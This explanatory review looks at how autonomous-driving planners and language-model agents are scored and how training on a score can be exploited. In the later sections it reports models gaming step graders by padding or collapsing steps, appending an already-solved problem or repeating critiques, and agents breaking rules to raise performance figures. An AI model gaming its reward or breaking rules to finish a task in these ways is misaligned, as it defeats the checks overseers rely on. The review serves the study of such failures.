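$$DA = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{clean pass} \mid \text{passable}] + \Pr[\text{stop} \mid \text{blocked}]\big)$$

A car that passes cleanly in 18 of 24 runs at passable gaps and stops in 9 of 12 runs at blocked ones scores ½(0.75 + 0.75) = 0.75. A car that always stops scores 0.5, and one that never stops scores at most 0.5, so neither strategy scores well.

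The overall results cover the parked cars and two tests of turning left across oncoming traffic. In those two tests, the car should go if the gap between oncoming cars is long enough to cross from a standstill with half a second to spare, and wait if the gap is too short even for a car that is already moving.

| Driving program | Average driving score | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based driver | 79.8 | 0.74 |
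| TFv6 | 75.5 | 0.60 |
| PlanT 2.0 (first of three trained versions) | 72.6 | 0.56 |
| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 |
| TF++ | 59.5 | 0.49 |

PlanT 2.0 and BridgeDrive have almost the same driving score, but BridgeDrive's decision accuracy is less than half of PlanT 2.0's. TF++ has the lowest driving score even though it stopped at every blocked gap between the parked cars.

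Learned programs had the most trouble with waiting. Each program met 29 gaps in traffic that were too short. The rule-based driver waited at 13 of them, TFv6 at six and BridgeDrive at three, while the other learned programs never waited. Two of those, TF++ and HiP-AD, almost always stopped for parked cars, so stopping for a stationary obstacle doesn't mean a program can judge moving traffic.

The labels depend on choices such as the 2.30-metre limit and the half-second margin. When Bulat and colleagues varied these, the rule-based driver and TFv6 remained at the top and SimLingo and BridgeDrive at the bottom, but the order in the middle changed. The uncertainty ranges of the top two also overlap.

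Decision accuracy counts both a needless stop and a collision at a passable gap as failures, so the careful car in the vending-machine example would not score higher on this measure either. A car can also make up for failing to stop when it should by getting through more of the passable gaps.

That happened when Bulat and colleagues applied the same method to a warehouse robot. They trained its navigation program further on examples from two of three aisle layouts and tested it on all three. On the third layout, the original program had stopped in all 15 runs with a blocked gap but passed cleanly in only 11 of the 35 with a passable one. After they trained the whole network further, the robot passed cleanly in all 35 and hit the obstacle in all 15. Across the three layouts, its decision accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50, although it no longer stopped at any blocked gap.

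## Whether a higher score means better driving

A planner can score higher because it drives better or because it exploits something the formula leaves out. Researchers have compared NAVSIM's two scores, PDMS and EPDMS, with human judgement and other driving tests, and have examined how planners drive after training to maximise such scores. The scores rank existing planners fairly well, but a higher score is much weaker evidence of better driving once a planner has been trained to maximise it.

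### Which path people prefer

The drivers in NAVSIM's recordings are trained operators, so a score that matches human judgement should give them nearly full marks. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that these drivers average 90 out of 100 on EPDMS. They fail the lane-keeping check in 13% of test scenes and, as on PDMS, lose points for progress. Many of these low marks are for sensible driving, such as moving over to pass a stopped vehicle or slowing down out of caution.

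Song and colleagues built a test of 1,166 pairs of paths from such scenes. Each pair contains the human driver's path and one from a fixed library. In 663 pairs, one path stays in its lane, while the other leaves it and makes at least 20 percentage points more progress. In the other 503, the paths differ only in progress, and the human's is slower. The main author judged which path in each pair was better and discarded pairs where neither clearly was.

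EPDMS gave the preferred path the higher score in only 41.4% of pairs, which is worse than chance. The weights help explain why. Suppose a van blocks the lane. A car that moves over to pass it makes 95% of the reference progress but fails lane keeping, and a car that waits behind it makes 70%. If everything else is perfect, the passing car scores 85.9 and the waiting car 90.6. Passing scores higher only if it adds more than 40 percentage points of progress.

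The official EPDMS would often avoid this mistake, because its filter gives full marks on any check that the human driver also failed. Song and colleagues' formula omits the filter. With the filter, the human's path would get the higher score whenever the human left the lane and made more progress, so 41.4% probably understates how well the official score agrees with people.

The choice of pairs also lowers the figure, since Song and colleagues looked for scenes where they expected EPDMS to fail. In the 503 pairs that differ only in progress, EPDMS always scores the faster path higher, and the annotator agreed in 199 of them. The test leaves out ordinary comparisons, such as a safe path against one that hits a parked car.

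Song and colleagues also trained a vision-language model to judge the pairs, and its choice matched the annotator's 76.0% of the time. But the annotator preferred the human's path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so always choosing the human's path would have matched 78.2% of the time. The human's path is not labelled in the model's input. When Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two paths, the model's answer changed in 18% of pairs.

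Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, reused the test set after removing pairs that they considered ambiguous. These are the results on the remaining 862 pairs:

| Judge | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 56.5% |
| Distance from the human's path | 70.5% |
| DriveCritic | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge (larger version) | 82.8% |

Sun and colleagues write that GPT-4 drafted the labels and people checked them, but Song and colleagues write that their main author labelled the whole test set and that they used GPT-5 only for part of the training set. Song and colleagues' account is probably right, because they created the labels. They did not measure whether a second person would have chosen the same labels.

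EPDMS's agreement with the annotator rose from 41.4% to 56.5% mainly because the set of pairs changed. Sun and colleagues removed 304 pairs, exactly the number of progress-only pairs in which the annotator had preferred the slower, human path. The review may have removed all of those pairs, leaving only progress-only pairs that EPDMS gets right. The 70.5% for distance from the human's path is consistent with this. That measure always favours the human, and the annotator preferred the human in 608 lane-keeping pairs, which is 70.5% of the remaining 862 pairs. Neither of the two EPDMS percentages shows how often EPDMS is right in general.

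Sun and colleagues also asked people whether the driving in recorded clips was reasonable, and tested the scores against their answers on 1,083 of these clips. When a reasonable clip and an unreasonable one are picked at random, EPDMS scores the reasonable one higher about 58% of the time, compared with 79% for DriveJudge and 50% for chance. These clips are unusually hard for EPDMS because Sun and colleagues had searched for human driving that scored low on its rules.

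DriveJudge keeps the rules of EPDMS but uses a vision-language model to select which of them apply to a scene. If a van blocks the lane, for example, the model can switch off the lane-keeping rule, and ordinary code then calculates the rest of the score. This is a sensible way to handle exceptions, but the formula would leave a crash unpenalised if the model switched off the collision rule by mistake, even though the model is instructed to treat collisions as critical.

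The two scores still rank planners almost identically. When Sun and colleagues scored eight planners with both, only third and fourth place swapped. Some of this agreement comes from both scores using the same rules. But the agreement also suggests that EPDMS can score many difficult scenes wrongly and still rank planners reasonably well, because its errors affect them all in similar ways.

### Waymo's deductions by hand

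*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter falling over in front of the car. Human raters score three possible paths for each situation. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when a path has several faults.

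A planner's path then gets its marks from the rated paths near it. Three and five seconds into the plan, the scorer draws a rectangle around the position on each rated path. A planner inside the rectangle receives that path's rating s, and one outside receives

$$s \times 0.1^{\,q-1}, \qquad q = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{along}}}{\tau_{\text{along}}},\; \frac{\Delta_{\text{across}}}{\tau_{\text{across}}}\right)$$

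Here Δ is the distance from the rated path, along or across the direction of travel, and τ is the distance allowed. At 40 km/h or more, the five-second rectangle allows 7.2 metres along the path and 1.8 metres across it. A plan 2.7 metres to the side of a path rated 10 has q = 1.5 and gets 3.2 points. If the plan was inside the rectangle at three seconds, its average score is 6.6. The scorer uses the best match at each moment and raises any final score below 4 to 4.

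This method can reward a car for leaving the road to avoid an emergency, which PDMS would score as zero. It also doesn't need a list of every object's position, so it can handle the flock of birds. But the minimum score of 4 hides how bad the worst mistakes are. A planner that copies a path rated 1 gets 4 points, and so does one that turns right when all three rated paths turn left.

Xu and colleagues compared the scores of 19 entries with each entry's average distance from the human's path and found only a mild relationship, which is a good reason not to rely on distance alone. The comparison did not include PDMS, so it does not show how often PDMS would agree with Waymo's raters.

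### Predicting the result of a longer drive

Researchers have also checked whether planners with high NAVSIM scores do well in closed-loop tests, where the car's actions change what it sees next. *NAVSIM* reports that PDMS tracks nuPlan's closed-loop score better than an older score based on distance from the human's path. Cao and colleagues found that scores on the two-stage EPDMS test correlate strongly with closed-loop scores, especially among planners that learn from data. However, nuPlan's closed-loop score has many of the same components, so some agreement is expected.

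Wang and colleagues made a harder comparison, between PDMS and the driving score on Bench2Drive, which uses a different simulator and other traffic that reacts. They collected published results for 15 systems, eight of which had complete results on both benchmarks. They then calculated rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures put the systems in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated:

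| NAVSIM measure | Correlation with Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |

For seven systems, Wang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.36 between distance from the human's path and driving score, although the correlation calculated from their printed values is about −0.14. A useful error measure would have a correlation close to −1, so PDMS is the better predictor.

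SafeDrive's rank differs most between the two benchmarks, at third on PDMS and fifth on Bench2Drive. It has the best marks of the eight for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower rank on Bench2Drive to caution, which they say leads to timeouts and penalties for slow driving. But the scores compared here follow Bench2Drive's own rules, which leave out the slow-driving penalty, so caution could have lowered SafeDrive's score only through timeouts and blocked runs.

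With only eight systems, one unusual planner can change the results a lot. Without SafeDrive, the correlation for collisions rises from 0.45 to about 0.67. The collision marks all fall between 97.8 and 99.5, so they don't separate the planners well. The same software's score can also vary by about 5 points between Bench2Drive runs, enough to change some places in the ranking.

Bench2Drive's driving score is not a perfect standard either, because a car can raise it by pushing past an obstacle. Bulat and colleagues' decision accuracy metric reveals this fault.

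Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler score that multiplies only the marks for staying on the drivable area and for progress. It has the same correlation as PDMS, 0.90, so leaving out collisions would not make the score any worse at ranking these eight planners. But training a planner on this simpler score would be dangerous, because the planner would lose no points for hitting a pedestrian on the road.

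### Goodhart's law

The simple score can rank existing planners well because those that stay on the road and make good progress also tend to be better at other things. Training a planner to maximise the score can break this correlation, because the planner learns whatever raises the score most easily, and its other abilities need not improve.

This is an example of Goodhart's law (named after the economist Charles Goodhart), the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law does not always hold. Training on a score can still improve driving if the score covers enough of what matters or the planner has no easy way to exploit the gaps.

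Results on the training target can't show whether a planner drives better or has learned to exploit the score. Among the Waymo entries, Poutine was trained with the raters' score as its reward and reached 7.99, while AutoVLA was trained to reduce its distance from the human's path and reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps most when the reward matches the test. This is plausible, but a planner that had learned to exploit the raters' score would produce the same result.

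### Planners before and after training

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares planners before and after optimisation, using measures the score leaves out. Most of the planners first learned to imitate human drivers and then trained further with reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive and NoRD used PDMS as the reward. Qwen-Drive's reward had similar components, plus a term for staying close to the human's path. DiffusionDrive's two versions may differ in more than their training.

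These are the results on NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes. (DiffusionDrive's first version is the one before reinforcement learning.) Heading jitter measures how much a plan zigzags, so lower is better, while higher is better in the other columns:

| Planner | PDMS | Lane keeping | Driving direction | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
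| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Every planner gained on PDMS, but only NoRD also improved on the other three measures. ReCogDrive-2B failed lane keeping in about 700 more scenes after training than before. (Qwen-Drive's change in driving direction is too small to distinguish from chance.)

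Zhu and colleagues attribute these hidden losses to three features of the score: it omits some behaviour, uses pass-or-fail limits, and is calculated only after a controller has smoothed the plan.

#### Omission

PDMS leaves out driving direction. To test the effect of this, Zhu and colleagues took plans that followed the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres without changing their speed. They kept 42 pairs, from 37 scenes, in which the original and shifted plans matched on everything PDMS measures, apart from tiny differences in progress.

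The shifted plans drove 8.8 metres the wrong way on average, yet PDMS changed by only 0.00002. If driving direction had been a gate, as it is in EPDMS, the score would have changed by about 0.80. If it had been included in the average with the same weight as comfort, the score would have changed by 0.16.

A planner can find this gap without further training. TOAD searches for a plan with a higher predicted score while the car is driving. In one test on difficult scenes, the plan with the highest predicted PDMS after one round of search scored 0.008 higher than before, but its mark for driving direction fell from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD limits this effect with extra penalties and rules about which plan the car may follow.

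#### Pass-or-fail limits

PDMS includes a comfort check, but it rarely affects the result. Across all the planners and scenes that Zhu and colleagues tested, only 410 of 291,504 plans (0.14%) failed it. Every plan that passes gets the same comfort mark, however smooth or rough it is.

This produces many ties. DiffusionDrive's second version chooses from 800 candidate plans. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several plans shared the highest PDMS, and a typical tie involved about 147 plans. Heading jitter among the tied plans ranged from 0.43 to 7.29 radians, so a smooth plan could get the same score as one that swung from side to side.

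Some changes below a limit don't matter to a passenger. In nuPlan, reinforcement learning raised the Plan-R1 planner's average peak jerk along the direction of travel from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³, and its comfort score showed no clear change. The ride was still gentle, since the limit is 4.13 m/s³. The planner's overall score rose from 0.855 to 0.889, and it stayed on the road more often.

#### The controller between plan and score

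In NAVSIM's simulation, a controller steers the car along the planned positions and smooths out much of the zigzagging and many sudden speed changes before the comfort check measures the car's movement.

After reinforcement learning, Qwen-Drive's plans called for an average peak braking of 1.88 m/s², up from 0.66, but the simulated car's peak was only 0.53 m/s². In another test, Zhu and colleagues smoothed the positions in DiffusionDrive's plans, which removed 70% to 74% of the heading jitter but changed the average PDMS by less than 0.01. In one scene, a visibly wobbling plan scored 0.979, while the human driver scored 0.878.

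A graded comfort score doesn't solve this, because it still measures movement after smoothing. Zhu and colleagues tried three graded scores, and DiffusionDrive's second version kept 65% to 98% of its lead over the first version.

Smoothing can be acceptable because real cars also need a controller, and passengers feel the car's actual motion rather than the planned motion. It becomes a problem if the planner comes to depend on a controller that the real car doesn't have.

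### The same planner with another controller

To test this, Zhu and colleagues ran planners on 288 difficult scenes in a simulator that let the planners make a new plan every half second for four seconds. They used two methods to move the car. In one, a controller followed the plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car exactly at each planned position. The first plan in each scene was identical under both methods.

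The table shows how much PDMS changed after reinforcement learning, or after adding search in the case of TOAD:

| Planner | With the controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

For three of the planners, training helped or hurt depending on how the simulator moved the car. With the controller, Qwen-Drive left the road in 66 scenes before training and 27 after. With playback, training raised the number from 26 to 111.

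The damage built up through repeated planning. When Qwen-Drive had to keep its first plan, switching to playback changed its score after training by only 0.005. When it could replan, most of its plans predicted that the car would soon slow down, but each new plan tended to set a higher speed than the previous one had predicted for the same moment. In one scene, the car went from 18 to 62 km/h in four seconds and left the road.

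A possible explanation is that playback feeds irregularities in the plan back to the planner. If a plan contains a brief jump in speed, the simulator gives the car that speed, and the next plan starts from it. The controller would have smoothed out the jump. Zhu and colleagues did not isolate this effect, so other differences between the two methods could also be responsible.

These results show that a gain measured with one controller may not carry over to another, so a developer who changes the controller has to test again. They don't establish that reinforcement learning made the three planners worse on real roads, because playback ignores the limits of a real car's engine, brakes and tyres, which makes it less realistic than the controller. The scenes were also short and unusually hard, and the other traffic did not react.

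### Why NoRD improved

NoRD is good evidence that training on PDMS can work. It improved on almost every measure that Zhu and colleagues examined, and it kept its gain under both ways of moving the simulated car. The one exception was how closely the car followed the plan, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

NoRD's plans come from a fixed set of paths based on human driving, which may prevent it from producing the zigzags that appeared in other planners. It also started from a much lower score, so it could gain a lot by fixing ordinary mistakes. Even after training, it scored below ReCogDrive-2B's starting point. Zhu and colleagues consider both explanations possible but untested. Retraining NoRD without the fixed set of paths would be a fair test.

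NoRD also shows how an average can mislead even when driving improves. Its average progress score rose by 0.091, although its plans became slightly slower and shorter. PDMS gives no credit for progress when a plan fails a gate, and NoRD passed the gates in 92.3% of scenes, up from 81.7%. In the scenes it passed, progress rose only from 0.846 to 0.847. The higher average therefore came from fewer crashes and fewer departures from the road.

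*DriveReward* (2026) trained a planner on PDMS as predicted by a separate model, and the planner's driving score in a closed-loop test rose from 40.2 to 51.4. This gain is better evidence of improved driving than a higher PDMS would have been, because the planner was trained on PDMS and the gain came on a different test.

### Adding components

Scoring the missing behaviour is only a partial remedy. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans with EPDMS, DiffusionDrive's gain shrank from 0.029 to 0.003, too little to distinguish from zero. But ReCogDrive-2B still gained 0.019, even though its lane keeping clearly worsened. Lane keeping has a weight of only 2/16 in the average, so its fall of 0.058 lowered the average by about 0.007, which improvements elsewhere easily offset.

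The full two-stage test was stricter, because the planners had to make new plans. These are the combined scores:

| Planner | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.278 | 0.270 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.263 | 0.255 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.303 | 0.306 |
| NoRD | 0.178 | 0.257 |

Only NoRD's change is large enough to rule out chance. ReCogDrive-2B's score for extended comfort, which measures whether successive plans are consistent, fell from 0.764 to 0.329 in the first stage. Extended comfort has a weight of 2/16, so this drop could lower the first-stage score by up to 0.055. The planners also worked from computer-generated images instead of recorded ones, which may explain some of the lost gain.

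These planners had not trained on EPDMS, so the test shows only that extra components can expose a problem. TOAD provides some evidence that they can also prevent one. When it searched with a target that included driving direction, its direction score rose slightly, from 0.993 to 0.994 on the original scenes. This version of TOAD also differed in other ways, so the target may not be the only reason.

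New rules can also introduce new faults. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, tested EPDMS and its filter with a blind driver that goes straight ahead and receives no information about other road users. On the same NAVSIM test scenes, the blind driver scored higher than the recorded human drivers, 79.6 to 74.0.

The direct cause was a numerical error. With the software versions that Wei and colleagues installed from the benchmark's documentation, the speed calculation became unstable and sent simulated cars kilometres off the road. This happened to the human drivers' cars too, so the human drivers failed the checks for staying on the road, driving direction and lane keeping. The filter then gave the blind driver full marks on all three checks in almost every scene.

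When Wei and colleagues calculated speeds directly from the planned positions, the human drivers scored 88.9 and the blind driver 13.3. In a smaller test, leaving the filter on and replacing only the unstable calculation also put the blind driver back in last place. The error depends on the software and the machine, so published EPDMS results are not necessarily wrong. One planner with a published score of 41.7 scored 41.7 again with newer software and zero with the affected versions.

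### Showing the parts and testing again

Wang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both recommend publishing the component scores beside the total, which would have revealed ReCogDrive's worse lane keeping at once. But a component score can be misleading too. A comfort test that 99.86% of plans pass is a weak measure of comfort, and Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's comfort measure favours cars that stall. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the measured quantities, such as peak jerk in m/s³, for both the plan and the car's actual movement.

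They also recommend checking the score again after a planner has trained on it, because a score that distinguished well between the old plans may not distinguish between the new ones. Developers can repeat the drive with another controller and let the planner replan. They can also make small changes that ought to matter, such as moving a plan into the oncoming lane, and check whether the score changes.

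A blind driver is easy to add to these checks. If it outscores planners that can see the traffic, something is wrong with the scoring. But passing this test does little to show that the scoring is sound, because PDMS could rank a blind driver last and still not penalise 8.8 metres of driving on the wrong side of the road.

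## Deductions for the steps of language-model agents

A program that scores driving can compare the car's position with a map and its speed with a legal limit. Language-model agents, which answer questions, write code or operate software for their users, work in steps that are lines of reasoning or tool calls (requests to another program, for example to cancel a booking). These steps have no ready-made standard like a map or a speed limit, so developers either train a second model to judge them or write rules for each task and check whether the agent breaks them.

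### Marking the answer or the working

Suppose a bus starts with 40 passengers, half of them get off and 10 more get on. The bus now has 30 passengers. A model writes that half of 40 is 10, subtracts 10 from 40, leaves out the new passengers and also gets 30. Outcome supervision trains a model on whether the final result is right, so this solution gets full marks. Process supervision marks each step, so the solution loses marks for the error in its first line.

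*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on grade-school word problems. To produce the step marks, people read a model's solution and identified the first major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and every step from the mistake onward counted as incorrect. If the first major mistake in a ten-line solution was in the second line, nine lines therefore counted as incorrect. Even on these problems, the researchers had to drop about 20% of the marks because some annotators often disagreed with the others and some problems were ambiguous.

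These are the results for four of their models. Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a grader (a second model that estimates whether a solution is right) helped choose among them. The last column covers only problems the model answered correctly.

| Training | Wrong final answer | Faulty step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
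| Human solutions, then a step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Human solutions, then an answer-based grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The first model got nearly as many answers right as the others, but its working was faulty about three times as often. Without a grader, the error rates for final answers were even closer, at 23.5% after training on final answers and 22.3% after imitating human solutions. But the figures for faulty steps are uncertain. The 12.4% figure falls to 2.1% if two raters must both call a step wrong, and rises to 22.8% if one is enough.

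The table doesn't show that human marks for each step are essential. The answer-based grader was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its marks agreed more closely with the human step marks than with its training labels. Uesato and colleagues found this surprising and warned that it may be specific to their dataset. A model that was trained with such a grader and never imitated human working reached 5.5% of its right answers through faulty steps.

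Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and got a clearer result. Process supervision produced significantly more correct final answers, and their best model solved 78% of a representative sample of the problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8%.

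The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Longer and harder problems give a model more chances to make mistakes, so knowing where the mistakes are probably helps more. Lightman and colleagues also released 800,000 human marks for individual steps, about 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues used. Both sets of problems are easy for current models, so these results now matter mainly as evidence about grading methods.

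### Where the step marks come from

Few developers can pay people to mark hundreds of thousands of steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several alternatives to human marking. One, Math-Shepherd, stops a solution after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and marks the step by how often the final answer is correct. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step might get 0.75. *LeanPRM* takes its step marks from Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and uses them to train a grader that reads ordinary mathematical prose.

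Marks from continuations measure how likely the task is to succeed after a step, not whether the step was right. A wrong step therefore gets a high mark if the model usually corrects it later. This is a serious gap for agents. Suppose an agent emails a customer's address to the wrong person and then completes the booking it was asked to make. If the final check covers only the booking, every continuation succeeds and the email gets a perfect mark.

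*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is less clear-cut for agents than for mathematics, so graders for agents have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. Its own method instead uses a program with fixed checks to test whether each step matches the tool's declared input and output types. These checks need no human marks and are much harder to fool than a learned grader, but they cover little. They would catch a refund request with no amount, but not a refund to somebody who wasn't owed one.

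Learned graders also make mistakes on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step graders typically fail to generalise to mathematics harder than MATH and GSM8K, the word problems that Uesato and colleagues used. The graders also did worse than critic models, language models that write a step-by-step review of a solution.

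### How models exploit step graders

To train a model, the developer has to turn the grader's opinion of each step into a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a common form:

$$r_t = \log q_t$$

Here q_t is the grader's estimate of the probability that step t is correct. A probability can't exceed 1, so its logarithm, the reward, is never positive, and any step the grader doubts loses points. A step the grader is 99% sure of loses 0.01 points, and one it is 50% sure of loses 0.69. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total behaves like CARLA's old product of penalty factors.

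It also has a similar fault, because more steps mean more deductions. Ten steps at 95% each lose 0.51 points in total, while a single step at 70% loses 0.36. A model that maximized only this reward would skip the working and state an answer that the grader rates as only moderately likely to be correct.

Averaging the marks creates the opposite incentive. Suppose a solution has four steps with marks of 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, which average 0.80. If the model adds six trivial steps that each get a 1, the average rises to 0.92, although the doubtful step is still there.

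*ScalePRM* (2025) reports both kinds of behaviour in training. With a reward that gave 40% weight to the average step mark and 60% to the verdict on the whole solution, the number of steps rose steadily along with the reward. With another reward, which had no penalty related to the number of steps, the models collapsed to single-step solutions. In a third exploit, the model failed at the given problem and then appended a different problem that was already solved, and the grader gave the whole response full marks. A rule about the format of an answer blocks this exploit.

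*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a grader model to write critiques and rewarded it when they resembled critiques by people. An early version of the reward counted how many of the human points the model covered, so the model wrote too many critiques. A later version also accounted for unnecessary critiques. After long training, the model began repeating identical critiques, and its reward for the critiques rose while its reward for the final judgement fell. The researchers then added an instruction to check for repetition first.

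These are examples of Goodhart's law, and they are easy to spot because the final answers can be checked independently of the grader. When a model in *VeriGate* (2026) trained on the step grader's score alone, the score rose quickly but the share of correct final answers stayed nearly flat. One response had a neat step-by-step layout and a high score, but it contained a basic error and ended in a wrong answer.

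*VeriGate* addresses this by using the step grader only when all eight attempts at a problem are wrong. The learning method compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem, so when every attempt scores zero, the model learns nothing from the final answers. The step grader then ranks the attempts. On every other problem, only the final answer counts, which leaves the model fewer chances to exploit the grader's weaknesses. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists a similar method for writing code, in which the reward for good reasoning depends on the result of running the program, so the test result works like one of NAVSIM's gates.

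It is still unclear how much these remedies help. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) notes that researchers have studied the weaknesses of step graders much less than those of answer graders, even as more developers rely on step graders. Most of the exploits above also come from mathematics, where a computer can usually check the final answer. Without such a check, on a task such as advising a customer, a developer might see only the rising score and miss the exploit.

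### Agents that break rules to finish a task

For tool calls, an evaluator can often avoid a learned grader, because the calls leave traces in a database or a log. A common score multiplies completion by compliance. *SkillHarness* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer, calls this completion under policy:

$$\text{CUP} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i\,P_i$$

C_i is 1 if the agent completes task i, and P_i is 1 if it follows the safety policy throughout. A task counts as completed under policy only if both are 1, so a single violation removes all credit for that task. Suppose one agent completes 80 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 20 of those, and another completes 70 and breaks a rule in 5 of those. The first agent completes more tasks, but the second completes more under policy, 65 to 60.

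The gap between the two scores is the share of tasks that the agent completed while breaking a rule. *SkillHarness* says that a large gap indicates a safe but ineffective agent. Under its own formula, however, such an agent would have almost no gap, because it completes few tasks and breaks no rules.

*AutoOntologyBench* (2026) uses the same kind of gate and counts only forbidden actions that changed the system as violations. If the system rejects a forbidden request, the benchmark logs the attempt but deducts nothing. This is reasonable for measuring damage but weak as a measure of the agent's caution, because an agent that tried twenty forbidden deletions would keep its full score as long as the system blocked them all.

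The benchmark also reports cost per valid success, which divides everything the agent used, including on failed attempts, by the number of tasks it completed without a violation. If an agent uses a million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on 100 tasks and completes 50, all without a violation, the figure is 20,000 tokens. If the agent broke a rule in 10 of those 50, the figure rises to 25,000.

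The effect of such gates on a ranking depends on how often agents break the rules. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software for managing customers. Of its 555 tasks, 165 forbid certain actions, certain inputs to a tool or changes to protected records. Across 16 test runs, agents obeyed all of these prohibitions in 2,408 of 2,640 trials, or 91.2%. Most failures on the 165 tasks came from incomplete or incorrect work, so removing the prohibitions would probably have changed few results.

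Agents may behave worse when breaking a rule helps them. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests for agents that understand a rule but break it to improve a performance figure, without an attacker or an instruction to misbehave. The car that pushes past an obstacle to complete its route is a similar case. A score for completion alone would be most misleading in these cases.

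### One rule with two readings

When a violation already makes a task fail, a further deduction counts the same mistake twice. This can happen in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from airline and shop customers. If an agent cancels a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow it to cancel, the database ends up in the wrong state and the task fails. *NOMOS* (2026), which was tested on τ²-bench, converts a company's written policy into checks that block forbidden tool calls before they run. Blocking a call gives the agent a chance to find another solution, and airline tasks succeeded more often with the checks than without.

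On the shop tasks, plain success moved slightly the other way. *NOMOS* attributes this to the sequence of the agents' actions. The shop allows one change per order, so an agent that changes the items first can no longer change the address, with or without the checks.

When *NOMOS* discounted successes that broke the policy, the result depended on how the clause about getting the customer's confirmation was interpreted. If a customer agrees to three changes at once, the looser reading accepts that agreement for all three, while the stricter reading requires a separate agreement for each. The checks produced a significant gain under the stricter reading and no clear gain under the looser one. So the same runs favoured the agent without checks slightly, the agent with checks, or neither, depending on the score and the reading of this one rule. Driving benchmarks also have to choose how far a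 car may go over the edge of the road, but the position of the edge isn't in dispute.

A strict policy can also make a task impossible. *Permission Denied* (2026) grades coding agents under increasingly strict security policies. Before interpreting any result, the researchers replay each task's standard solution under the strictest policy. If that fails, they try to write one that complies. When the policy forbids something the task requires, they classify the task as blocked by design, so that nobody mistakes a correct refusal for a lack of skill. They also review runs in which the agent reached the goal but the test program reported a failure.

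### Credit for stopping to ask

An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, just as a parked car hits nobody. *BARC-Bench* (2026) accepts this problem deliberately. It gives agents ordinary requests that would cause harm if carried out carelessly, and an agent passes if it either finishes safely or stops to ask the user before doing any harm. A single harmful action makes the attempt unsafe. Each agent gets five attempts per task, and the task counts only if all five are clean:

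$$\text{safety pass}^5 = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \prod_{i=1}^{5} (1 - v_{t,i})$$

T is the set of tasks, and v is 1 if attempt i on task t crossed a safety boundary. An agent passes a task only if all five attempts are safe. If it is safe on 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it passes 77% of tasks (0.95⁵). If it is safe on 99% of attempts, it passes 95% of tasks. This score is stricter than an average over attempts, so it suits actions that nobody can undo. But an agent that always stops to ask gets 100%, so the score is useful only alongside a measure of finished work.

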